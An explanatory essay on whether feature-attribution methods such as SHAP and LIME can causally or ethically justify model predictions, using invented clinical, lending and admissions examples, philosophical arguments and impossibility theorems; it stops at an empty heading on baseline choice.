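# Can feature-attribution explanations justify a model's predictions, causally or ethically?

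## What a feature attribution states, and what a justification must add

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides a statistical model's prediction among its inputs. Researchers publish these numbers to explain how a model reached its output, such as why it estimated one patient's risk of death at 28%. A justification gives reasons to believe a prediction or act on it. These reasons may be causal, such as evidence that a treatment would lower the patient's risk by a stated amount, or ethical, such as the fairness of giving one patient a scarce bed ahead of another. Whether attributions can supply either kind of reason matters most where people act on predictions about other people, and medicine has the most evidence.

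A predictive model is a formula or program that estimates something unknown about a case from what is already known about it. Developers fit the model to records of past cases, adjusting it until its estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Each input, such as a patient's age, a blood test result or whether the patient received a certain drug, is called a feature. A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. For example, grey hair would help predict heart attacks, but dyeing it would not prevent them.

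Attributions count from a baseline, a reference prediction that is often the model's average over all the patients in a dataset. Each feature receives a positive or negative number for its share in moving the prediction away from that baseline, and the shares obey a sum rule:

f(x) = baseline + sum of the attributions

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a patient with feature values x. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six existing methods produce explanations of this additive form. They also proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method that clinical papers now use most.

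SHAP rests on a rule from game theory for sharing out the result of joint work. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the rule with a taxi. If Alice calls the car the fare is 10 dollars, and Bob's joining adds another 10. If Bob calls it the fare is 15 dollars, and Alice's joining adds 5. The total is 20 dollars either way, but what each person adds depends on who comes first, so the rule averages over both orders: Alice owes 7.50 and Bob 12.50. SHAP treats features in the same way. It starts from the baseline, brings in the patient's actual feature values one at a time, records how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages each feature's movements over all possible orders. (Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the features not yet added, which matters when features are correlated.)

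*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, the other widely known method. LIME generates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's weights are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour near this one case and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

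SHAP is by far the most common explanation method in clinical work, though not in every field. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, 64 studies reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP. In the review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies with such methods used SHAP and one used LIME. In palliative care, however, plain rankings of feature importance were more common. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counts 45 studies with these rankings, nine with SHAP and one with LIME. According to the sepsis review, most studies used their explanations to rank features across all patients, and few connected them to a treatment decision or to anything clinicians did.

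### A worked example

Suppose a hospital predicts the risk of death after surgery with a model that has only two features:

risk = 0.02 + 0.10 × vasopressor + 0.04 × lactate

The model and its numbers are invented. A vasopressor is a drug, such as norepinephrine, that raises dangerously low blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The vasopressor feature equals 1 for a patient on the drug and 0 otherwise. Lactate, measured in millimoles per litre, can build up in the blood for several reasons, including a shortage of oxygen in the tissues. In this hospital, one patient in five is on a vasopressor, so the average of that feature is 0.2, and the average lactate is 1.5. The average prediction, which serves as the baseline, is therefore 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.10.

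For a patient who is on the drug and has a lactate of 4, the model predicts a risk of 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.28. In a linear model like this one, with the features treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

| Feature | This patient | Average | Difference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
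| Vasopressor | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Lactate | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The baseline of 0.10, plus 0.08 for the drug and 0.10 for lactate, equals the prediction of 0.28, so the sum rule holds. Averaging over orders changes nothing here, because each feature adds the same amount whether it comes first or second. Adding the drug first moves the prediction from 0.10 to 0.18, and lactate then moves it to 0.28. If lactate comes first, the prediction moves to 0.20 and then to 0.28. The order matters when a model has interactions, for instance if a high lactate raised the prediction more for a patient on the drug.

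For linear models, the original SHAP paper by Lundberg and Lee gives the formula's constant term, here 0.02, as the starting value. The shares would then add up to 0.20, which would break the paper's own sum rule. The starting value has to be the average prediction, as in the derivation in Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values*.

Although the invented model is simple, real models resemble it. For example, lactate and vasopressor use are both among the ten most influential features in a 2026 model of deaths in neurological intensive care, described in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*.

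A doctor looking at this patient's three numbers might want to know why the model output 28%, whether stopping the drug would lower the risk, and whether this patient should get the last intensive-care bed.

### Why did the model output 28%?

The prediction is 18 percentage points above the hospital average. The attribution correctly assigns 8 of those points to the vasopressor and 10 to the high lactate, which anyone can verify against the formula.

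The answer always depends on the comparison group, though. *Shapley Values* illustrates this with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. When Molnar compares one male Adelie penguin only with other Adelies, rather than with all penguins, body weight becomes the reason for its low predicted probability of being female. Similarly, if the doctors compare their patient only with others on vasopressors, whose lactate averages 3, the baseline becomes 0.24, the drug's share drops to zero because everyone in the group is on it, and lactate's share is 0.04. Both breakdowns are true, and readers can't tell which one they have if the report omits the baseline.

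The shares also don't show whether 28% is a good estimate. If every number in the formula were doubled, the prediction would be 56%, with a baseline of 0.20 and shares of 0.16 and 0.20. The sum rule would still hold exactly, so if 28% was right, the new breakdown would accurately account for a prediction twice as high as it should be. Evidence that the estimate is sound has to come from outside the attribution, above all from following similar patients and counting how many died.

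Ribeiro and colleagues had a more ambitious use for LIME, which was to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. In their opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The doctor can then decide whether to trust the prediction because she can compare this list with her own knowledge of flu. The method is most useful for exposing faults. They cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis; an explanation that listed the ID number as a leading factor would expose the error at once. That would be a good reason to reject a prediction, but a list with no absurd features is a much weaker reason to accept one, since a model can weigh sensible features badly.

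Even the question about the model is easy to answer only when the model is simple, like a formula with two features. Babic and colleagues argue that, for models with thousands of interacting parts, LIME and SHAP offer rationalizations after the fact and do not expose how the model works.

### Would stopping the drug lower the risk?

For a patient with the same lactate and no vasopressor, the model outputs 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18. Subtracting the drug's share from the original prediction gives 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20 instead, because the share of 0.08 is measured relative to an average patient, whose vasopressor value is 0.2. Switching the feature from 1 to 0 removes its full weight of 0.10.

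The 18% doesn't answer the doctor's question either. It is the prediction for patients with the same lactate whose doctors saw no need for a vasopressor, and whose blood pressure had probably not collapsed. Suppose the hospital's records show that, among patients with a lactate of 4, 28% of those on the drug died and 18% of those off it, and the model reproduces both figures exactly. The records don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug, and at least three possibilities fit the records equally well.

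| If the drug | Treated patients' risk on it | Their risk without it | Result of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| saves lives | 28% | 40% | 12 points higher |
| has no effect | 28% | 28% | no change |
| does harm | 28% | 18% | 10 points lower |

The model and its attribution of +0.08 are the same in all three rows. The difference between the model's predictions of 28% and 18% matches the drug's effect only in the last row. That row assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same lactate were equally ill before treatment, but doctors decide who gets vasopressors based partly on how ill patients are.

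Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, traces the confusion to an ambiguity in the word "why". Suppose a model diagnoses Jack, who has no symptoms, with a rare disease. When Jack asks why, he may mean what in the algorithm led to the diagnosis, or what in his body accounts for the disease. The question about the algorithm is easy to answer in principle, because an analyst can change any input and observe the output. The question about his body is harder to answer because of confounders, factors that influence both a feature and the outcome and so make the two correlate without one causing the other. In the vasopressor case, the confounder is how ill the patient was before treatment.

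SHAP's documentation gives the same warning in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg. They distinguish prediction tasks, where any stable correlation is useful, from causal tasks, where someone intends to change a feature and needs to know the effect. They write that making a model's correlations transparent with SHAP "does not make them causal". Clinical researchers often agree. In a study of deaths among elderly surgical patients with low blood oxygen, vasopressor use had by far the largest SHAP values. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool*, which reports the study, cautions that use of the drug may simply mark the sickest patients, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

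A causal answer would have to include two risks for patients like this one over the same period, one with the drug continued and one with it stopped. It would also have to include what the doctors would do instead, since stopping a vasopressor and giving nothing differs from replacing it with fluids or another drug. It would need grounds for treating patients who continue the drug as comparable to those who stop, either from a randomized trial or from an analysis that measured the confounders and adjusted for them. The difference between the two risks (the treatment effect) is normally an average over a group, because no patient can be both on and off a drug at once. Applying that average to this patient also requires judging that she resembles the group.

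Lactate has the larger attribution of the two, but it poses an additional problem because "lower the lactate" does not name a treatment. Doctors might restore the circulation, treat an infection or operate again, and each could lower lactate with a different effect on survival. The causal question therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the treatment.

### Should this patient get the intensive-care bed?

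A predicted risk of 28% could be a reason for or against admitting a patient to intensive care. One doctor may think the patient urgently needs help, while another may think intensive care is less likely to save the patient. Dividing the 28% among the model's input features does not help the doctors agree.

Feature attributions lack some of the causal information a justification needs. The model learned from patients treated on ordinary wards and in intensive care, so its output is not a patient's risk under either kind of care specifically. Suppose better evidence suggested that intensive care would lower one patient's risk of death from 30% to 26% and another's from 16% to 6%, and only one bed was free. The first patient is in greater danger, but the second would benefit more. A hospital that wants to save the most lives would give the bed to the second patient, while one that puts the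 worst-off first would give it to the first. The two hospitals could agree on all these risks and still choose differently, because they disagree about what the bed ought to be for.

An ethical answer would therefore have to state the benefits and harms to everyone competing for the bed, then state and defend the principle by which the hospital ranks them. The patient's own wishes count, as does any evidence that the model errs more often for some groups than for others. An attribution can help here, because a large share for a patient's ethnicity or type of insurance would be a reason to examine the model more closely. But the attribution doesn't supply the facts and principles needed to judge whether using such a feature is unfair.

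Babic and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how donated organs are allocated. They argue that the pattern of who receives organs must be morally satisfactory, and that explaining the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that it is. The case of the bed shows why an explanation is not sufficient, but the claim that it is not necessary is harder to defend, because someone who wants to contest an unfair allocation may first need to know what produced it.

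The same gap appears in lending decisions. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose predicted risk of default is 0.8. The attribution starts from a base value of 0.4, adds 0.3 for recent defaults and 0.2 for low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The lender refuses the loan because 0.8 exceeds its cut-off. These four numbers fully account for the predicted risk, but the refusal also depends on the cut-off, and none of them bears on where that should be.

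### How the terms are used

The literature does not use separate terms for these questions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) complain that researchers use "interpretability", "explanation" and "attribution" interchangeably, but they also describe explanation as a category that includes several kinds of "justifications". *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a 2026 guide for clinical researchers, calls SHAP's breakdown of a single prediction "individual-level reasoning", which could easily lead a doctor to expect medical reasons.

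Authors who define justification differ on what it requires. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification offers reasons intended to make the decision acceptable to the people it affects. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, require more: a justifiable algorithm must be able to help people understand why its decision is correct. A decision can meet one standard but not the other, since people sometimes accept decisions for bad reasons and reject decisions supported by good ones.

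From here on, an explanation of the model means a true account of how it reached its output, and a feature attribution is at most a partial explanation. An interpretation is what a reader takes the attribution to mean, which may go well beyond what the numbers support. Justification means good reasons to believe a prediction or act on it, whether or not they persuade anyone. A causal reason is a claim that changing some factor in the world would change the outcome by a stated amount. An ethical reason is a consideration of benefit, harm, fairness or rights that counts for or against acting. Philosophers make a related distinction between motivating reasons, which moved an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act.

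The evidence on whether attributions can still help justify predictions includes philosophical arguments, mathematical proofs, simulations with known causes, patient data and experiments with clinicians. Treatment-effect studies and fairness audits provide causal and ethical reasons more directly, and in some places the law requires decision-makers to give reasons for their decisions.

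## Philosophical arguments about reasons that explain and reasons that justify

A patient who asks why he is low on a waiting list may receive a list of factors with a number beside each. Several philosophers argue that what produced a decision is separate from what makes it right, so the list doesn't justify his place, though he could easily think it does. They argue that institutions should concentrate on what makes a decision right. Others reply that people can't judge a justification without knowing how the institution reached its decision.

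### The blood donor and the appeals court

Babic and colleagues introduce motivating and normative reasons with the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. He could ask his doctor for the same test but can't be bothered. His wish to know and his belief that donating will tell him are his motivating reasons, and they fully explain why he donated. They don't justify it, because on balance the normative reasons favoured going to the doctor, whose test would have told him just as much without putting anyone else at risk.

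Good acts can also have poor motives. A surgeon who operates only for the fee may still be doing what the patient needs, and knowing the surgeon's motive doesn't help the patient judge whether the operation is right for her.

Babic and colleagues use American federal appeals courts as a model for separating reasons that explain from reasons that justify. An appeals judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact, then checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. She may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but she reviews the reasons he gave and doesn't investigate his mind. Babic and colleagues want society to review algorithmic decisions the same way. They add that human minds are also much like black boxes, since people often don't know why they acted.

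The analogy is weak in one respect. A trial judge writes an opinion that lawyers can hold him to in later cases, whereas someone at the hospital has to write the model's justification after seeing its output, and the model may rank the next patient on quite different grounds. Babic and colleagues also concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so the real motive sometimes counts even in their own example.

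### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, a patient whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a donated kidney. He demands to know why. The hospital could give him feature attributions from LIME or SHAP, but Babic and colleagues argue that these would give him neither a reason that explains his placement nor one that justifies it.

Some argue that a feature attribution would fail as a motivating reason because attribution methods only approximate the model after the fact. For instance, the LIME weights that account for one applicant's refused loan would be wrong for another applicant. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom explaining an agent's behaviour by its intentions means assuming that it has beliefs and desires. A mechanical breakdown of a prediction does not refer to beliefs or desires.

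Whether the charge of inaccuracy holds depends on the model and the method. For the two-feature formula in the worked example, SHAP reports the model's arithmetic exactly, and a correct answer for one loan applicant isn't false because the correct answer for another is different. The point about beliefs and desires would hold even for a perfect method, but it matters less to Tom. He may simply want to know which facts about him lowered his place, and not care whether the system had a motive in the philosopher's sense. An accurate attribution would identify some of those facts.

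The claim that attributions don't supply normative reasons is much harder to rebut, because neither method tests whether a factor ought to count. If the system had learned to rank people lower for living in a poor district, the breakdown would list the district the same way it lists the chance that the transplant will succeed.

To justify Tom's place, Babic and colleagues would first compare his expected benefits and harms with those of other patients: how badly he needs a kidney, whether the transplant is likely to succeed, how well he would cope with major surgery, and how many years of good-quality life he stands to gain. They would also consider principles that hold regardless of consequences, such as a rule that race and religion must play no part. They think people should do this reasoning themselves, because facts alone can't settle which principle takes priority. They conclude that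 a model can be trusted without an explanation as long as it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

They then make Tom's case more extreme. Of the 100 patients in the queue, fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The system puts all the white patients in the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. The authors find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, but they consider the defence that a random draw set the order and gave everyone an equal chance. They leave open whether a justification should concern the procedure, the outcomes or both.

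The defence holds only if a draw actually produced the queue. That would be almost impossible to believe, since a fair draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Anyone who justifies a decision by its procedure therefore needs a true account of that procedure, although a feature attribution may not provide one. So the claim that explanation is unnecessary can hold only for justifications that rest on outcomes alone.

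Outcomes can also be hard to judge without such an account. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital whose policy is to treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and which ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white patients. If the white patients are sicker, the policy may still be defensible. If the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, the hospital is not treating the sickest first. Someone has to examine how the measure works to find out which is true.

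### Reasons the recipient can accept

Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification by whether the person affected can reasonably accept it. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who connects rationality with open discussion and the search for the best argument, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who holds that an argument succeeds by winning the reasoned agreement of its audience. For example, to justify refusing someone a loan because their income is too low, a lender would have to explain why it has an income threshold, how it chose the figure, and what it offers people who narrowly miss it.

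The paper applies this view to university admissions in France. Since 2018, school leavers have applied through Parcoursup, a national platform that uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm to match applicants with places according to the preferences of both sides. Universities and their departments choose their own criteria for assessing applicants. Rejected applicants lodge about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. A single department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests, which universities often answer with standard letters.

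Tajouri and colleagues sort the reasons on offer into four kinds and find that all of them fail.

| Kind of reason | What applicants received | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Help with the platform and its algorithm | Advice on which courses to apply for |
| Based on norms | Assurance that the system obeys the law | Places for good students on the courses of their choice |
| Based on shared values | An efficient match between applicants and places | Personal contact and recognition of their merit |
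| Based on dialogue | Almost no chance to discuss the decision | The real reasons, and a chance to argue their case |

This is good evidence that people can receive a true explanation and still lack a justification they accept, especially as the matching algorithm was never a black box. It is weaker evidence for the paper's preferred remedy, more dialogue, because the paper reinterprets existing interviews and surveys and doesn't compare applicants who had a real discussion with applicants who had none. The case also doesn't involve feature attributions.

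The applicants had good cause to ask for the real reasons. The rules forbid universities to select master's students by grades, according to research that Tajouri and colleagues cite, but the director of one law programme admitted that grades decide in practice. The admissions platform for master's courses records a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory" when those admitted were "excellent". An applicant might accept this explanation without ever learning why she was rejected.

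Justification therefore requires more than acceptance. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe an employer whose software rejects everyone who lives outside one wealthy neighbourhood. The employer says it hires nearby people to support the local economy, and applicants may find that reasonable even if the real purpose is to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Babic and colleagues reject agreement as the test of what is right, pointing out that slavery was wrong regardless of how many people supported it. Careful discussion would expose some false justifications, but people who reason well from false information can still endorse an unjust decision.

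### Norms and published goals

A justification might be easier to check if it had to cite a standard outside the system. According to Tajouri and colleagues, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that an explanation describes the system from within, while a justification compares the result with an external legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses a loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds the 45% limit in its credit policy. When the applicant objects that he has just found a permanent job, the lender answers that the limit protects borrowers from taking on too much debt and that it must apply the same limit to everyone. The applicant can check both the ratio and the policy, and he can argue about whether the policy is a good one.

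However, a norm can fit a decision made for other reasons. Suppose the lender's model refused the applicant because of his postcode, but his ratio of 46% is also over the limit. If the lender never waives the limit, it would have refused him anyway, and the norm still supports the result. If it often waives the limit for people from other postcodes, the norm is only an excuse. The cited norm and the applicant's ratio are the same in both cases, so he can't tell which case he is in without knowing how the lender treats other people.

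In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) propose that institutions publish a system's goal, a measure of how well the system achieves it, and the evidence behind that measure. They argue that if the goal is defensible, and the institution pursues it to a defensible degree and uses the model consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even when the prediction behind it is wrong. Publishing this information would let Tom argue about whether the kidney queue should save the most years of life or favour those who have waited longest, but it would not reveal that a clerk had entered his age incorrectly.

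### A moral right to know the rules

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the fullest argument for the other side. She begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose main character is executed without ever learning the charge against him. Her real-world example is Washington, D.C., which used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain their scores.

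These people lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and challenging mistakes or unfair treatment. She argues that people have a strong claim to these abilities in institutions that hold power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. Since people can't exercise these abilities in ignorance, she concludes that they have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law recognizes it.

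Vredenburgh's right entitles people to a general description of the rules and the main reasons for them, not to a feature attribution. People who want to plan also need to know what causes the outcomes that the rules reward. For example, a borrower needs to know what makes people more likely to repay loans. Vredenburgh doesn't usually require decision-makers to reveal the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. This puts her closer to Babic and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, because they would call the reasons for a rule a justification.

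One of her cases shows how much people can learn from a general rule. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would record 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, so the worker would appear to have wrongly claimed benefits while she had no income. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. An attribution that gave income a large share in the debt notice would have been true without revealing the averaging.

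Knowing that a factor counts may be of little use without knowing why it counts. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was rejected each time after a personality test. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. They would need to know what the employer thought the test measured and why that mattered for the job. An attribution with a large negative share for the test score would give them roughly the same information Behm got from his friend.

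Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, agree that people need to know the rationale for a decision, as well as how the system works, before they can contest it. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* defends a political version of the argument, that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, which opaque systems may make impossible.

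In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases no such right exists. They accept that explanations sometimes serve a moral purpose, but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed. Vredenburgh anticipates the problem of cost. She would let institutions describe complex systems with simpler, approximate rules, and she wants them to provide free experts, as welfare offices provide caseworkers. Babic and colleagues would object to the approximations, because people who later discover that an explanation was unfaithful may lose confidence in the whole system. Where a decision imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would also forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with the rules.

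### Rationalizations and discriminatory grounds

Suppose the hospital's system ranked Tom low because he is Black, and a review panel later finds a respectable reason for the same rank, such as a poor chance that the transplant would succeed. If only outcomes matter, Tom has nothing to complain about, because a fair system would have given him the same rank. Many people would still think the hospital had wronged him. Ranking patients by race also affects others, since the next Black patient may have an excellent chance of success and still be ranked low.

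The example creates a difficulty for Babic and colleagues. One of their principles for kidney queues is that race should "never enter into the decision-making calculus", whatever the consequences. This principle is about the calculation itself, so checking who received kidneys isn't enough to confirm that a hospital followed it. Their example of an organ-allocation formula that penalizes drivers of red sports cars creates a similar difficulty. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it, because anyone who understood this formula would trust it less. But that is a good reason to want to understand it, and they admit that an explanation can be enough to justify distrust.

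Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* makes the same point about college admissions. Someone who learns that the college counted her gender or her taste in music against her knows at once that it treated her unfairly. Explanations can therefore be evidence about fairness, even if they can't settle whether a decision was fair.

Babic and colleagues can reply that a requirement to give reasons forces an institution to commit to a claim that other people can attack, and that reviewers can compare its reasons across many decisions. If a hospital treats the sickest patients first and then switches to treating the poorest first, for instance, it has to account for the change. Such comparisons would catch an institution that keeps changing its reasons, but they might miss one that gives the same false reason every time.

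A stronger test is whether the decision responds to the reason the hospital gives. If the hospital says Tom ranks low because his transplant would probably fail, its staff can enter a better chance of success and see whether he moves up. They can also change his recorded race alone and see whether his rank changes. A justification that passes is more than a rationalization, because it cites something that affects the result. The test requires access to the model but not a feature attribution. It isn't conclusive, since other features, such as Tom's address, may carry information about his race.

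### Validation in place of explanation

In medicine, the case against requiring explanations rests mainly on a comparison with drugs. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol (acetaminophen) for decades, though researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues, citing London (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, attribute people's trust in such treatments to clinical testing and the institutions that oversee it. If the public thought a drug regulator didn't care about patients' safety, its approval would do little to build trust in a drug.

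Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, doubt that existing explanation methods can reassure anyone about a decision for a particular patient. They instead recommend thorough validation, which means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to build it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a reliable process can justify belief in its results even if nobody can follow its steps.

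However, validating a model is less informative than testing a drug. A drug trial compares the outcomes of patients who receive the drug with those of similar patients who don't. Validation of a prediction model normally compares its predictions with what later happened to patients. It can show that about 28 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 28% died, but not that any of them would have benefited if their doctors had known the figure. The equivalent of a drug trial would be one in which some doctors used the model and others did not.

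A reliable model isn't enough to justify even the belief that a particular patient's risk is 28%. Suppose half of the patients with that prediction have a condition that the model doesn't take as an input, and that 48% of those with the condition die, compared with 8% of those without it. The average is 28%, so the model passes validation. But a doctor who knows that her patient doesn't have the condition should believe the risk is 8%. The model's record is a good reason to believe its prediction only until she learns something relevant that the model left out.

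Reliability is also less helpful when the doctor and the model disagree, which is when she most needs to know which answer to trust. Suppose the model is right about a yes-or-no question in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and that their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the model is right in 18/26, or about 69%, of those. If the doctor knows nothing else, she should still accept the model's answer, but with much less confidence than its 90% record suggests.

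An attribution can help a doctor find a reason to doubt a prediction. In the worked example, lactate accounts for 10 of the 18 percentage points by which the patient's predicted risk exceeds the average. If the doctor knows that the laboratory left the blood sample standing too long, which can raise the lactate reading, she has a specific reason to doubt the prediction of 28%. If a repeat test gave a result of 1.5, the model's prediction would fall to 18%. She could have found the problem by checking every input and running the model again, but the attribution shows her where to look first. It can do this only if it describes the model accurately.

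Even a reliable prediction doesn't settle whether to act on it. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief, but she still has to deliberate about what would be best for the patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts when patients will die. Even if its predictions are excellent, the hospital has to decide whether telling patients would respect their dignity and autonomy, and some patients may not want to know. Neither validating the model nor explaining how it reached its estimate can answer that question.

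## Mathematical results on what attributions reveal about a model

An attribution can direct a doctor to a suspicious input only if it describes the model correctly. SHAP's shares always add up to the prediction, but readers usually also want to know things such as whether the model would output a lower risk if one value were lower, or whether it uses a certain feature at all. Several groups of researchers have proved that attributions can fail to answer such questions, even when the software calculates them exactly.

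### Opposite models with the same attribution

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known proof, which covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method obeys the sum rule, meaning that the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that moves in small steps from a reference input to the actual one and adds up how much each feature changes the output on the way.

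In an invented example of the problem, three models use lactate alone to predict the risk of death, and the hospital uses 100 past patients as its reference group.

| Lactate | Patients in the group | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 4 | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 2 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 4 | 36% | 20% | 28% |

Model A's average prediction is (90 × 8 + 4 × 20 + 2 × 28 + 4 × 36) / 100 = 10%. Model B swaps the predictions for lactates of 3 and 5, which leaves the average at 10% because four patients have each of those values. Model C's average is also 10%.

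For a patient with a lactate of 4, all three models output 28%, which is 18 percentage points above the baseline. Lactate is the only feature, so a complete method has to attribute all 18 points to it in every model. But if the patient's lactate were 3, the prediction would fall to 20% in model A, rise to 36% in model B and stay the same in model C. Integrated Gradients also gives lactate the same attribution in all three models, 20 points relative to a reference patient with a lactate of 1.

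The problem also occurs in models with more features, because of linearity. If the hospital adds the same vasopressor term to each of the three models, the vasopressor's share is the same in each, and lactate still gets 18 points.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst sees the attribution and has to decide between two claims about the model, such as that slightly lower lactate would lower the prediction (true of model A) or raise it (true of model B). Suppose both models give lactate a share of +18, and she answers "lower" 70% of the time when she sees that number. She is then right 70% of the time about model A and 30% of the time about model B. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would if she ignored the attribution and guessed at random. Any other rule gives the same total, because she sees the same number for both models. The theorem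 shows that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, every rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can do as badly as random guessing.

"Sufficiently rich" means roughly that a model can change its behaviour near the patient and make up for the change elsewhere, as model B does. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but a straight line doesn't, because changing its slope near the patient changes it everywhere.

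The theorem applies to several common uses of attributions. Someone looking for recourse, a change that would improve the model's decision about them, needs to tell model A from model B. Checking whether a model responds to a feature that shouldn't matter requires telling model C from the other two. In experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients could come close to random guessing on such tasks. Plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes at the patient's own values, sometimes did better. They don't obey the sum rule, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the example, the gradient would be positive for model A, negative for model B and zero for model C.

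### Attributions as advice

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust for every model. They say that a method provides recourse if it points towards a change that would satisfy the user whenever such a change is within reach. A method is robust if a tiny change in the user's features never makes the attribution change abruptly.

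Their example is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out from the background. (It was inspired by van Erven's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card.) Let d be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the site accepts the photo if d² is at least 1. The user can change d by at most 1. These numbers are invented, but they follow the steps of the argument:

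- At d = 0.5, the user has to brighten the person, because d = 1 is within reach and d = −1 is not. The attribution must be positive.
- At d = −0.5, the user has to darken the person, so the attribution must be negative.
- If the attribution never jumps, it must equal zero somewhere between these two points.
- At that point it recommends no change, although the user could still get the photo accepted.

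The model in this example is only a quadratic formula. Fokkema and colleagues also construct cases in which LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) fail to provide recourse. Providing recourse is easy if robustness doesn't matter. The software can find the nearest photo that the site would accept and report the difference, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, but its advice then jumps from "darken" to "brighten" as d passes zero.

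Such a jump may not do any harm. Two people with nearly identical photos would get opposite advice, which looks arbitrary, but the advice would work for both. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could return several attributions, so a user near the middle would see both options. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to giving people a single list of numbers than to giving them advice.

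### The choice of baseline

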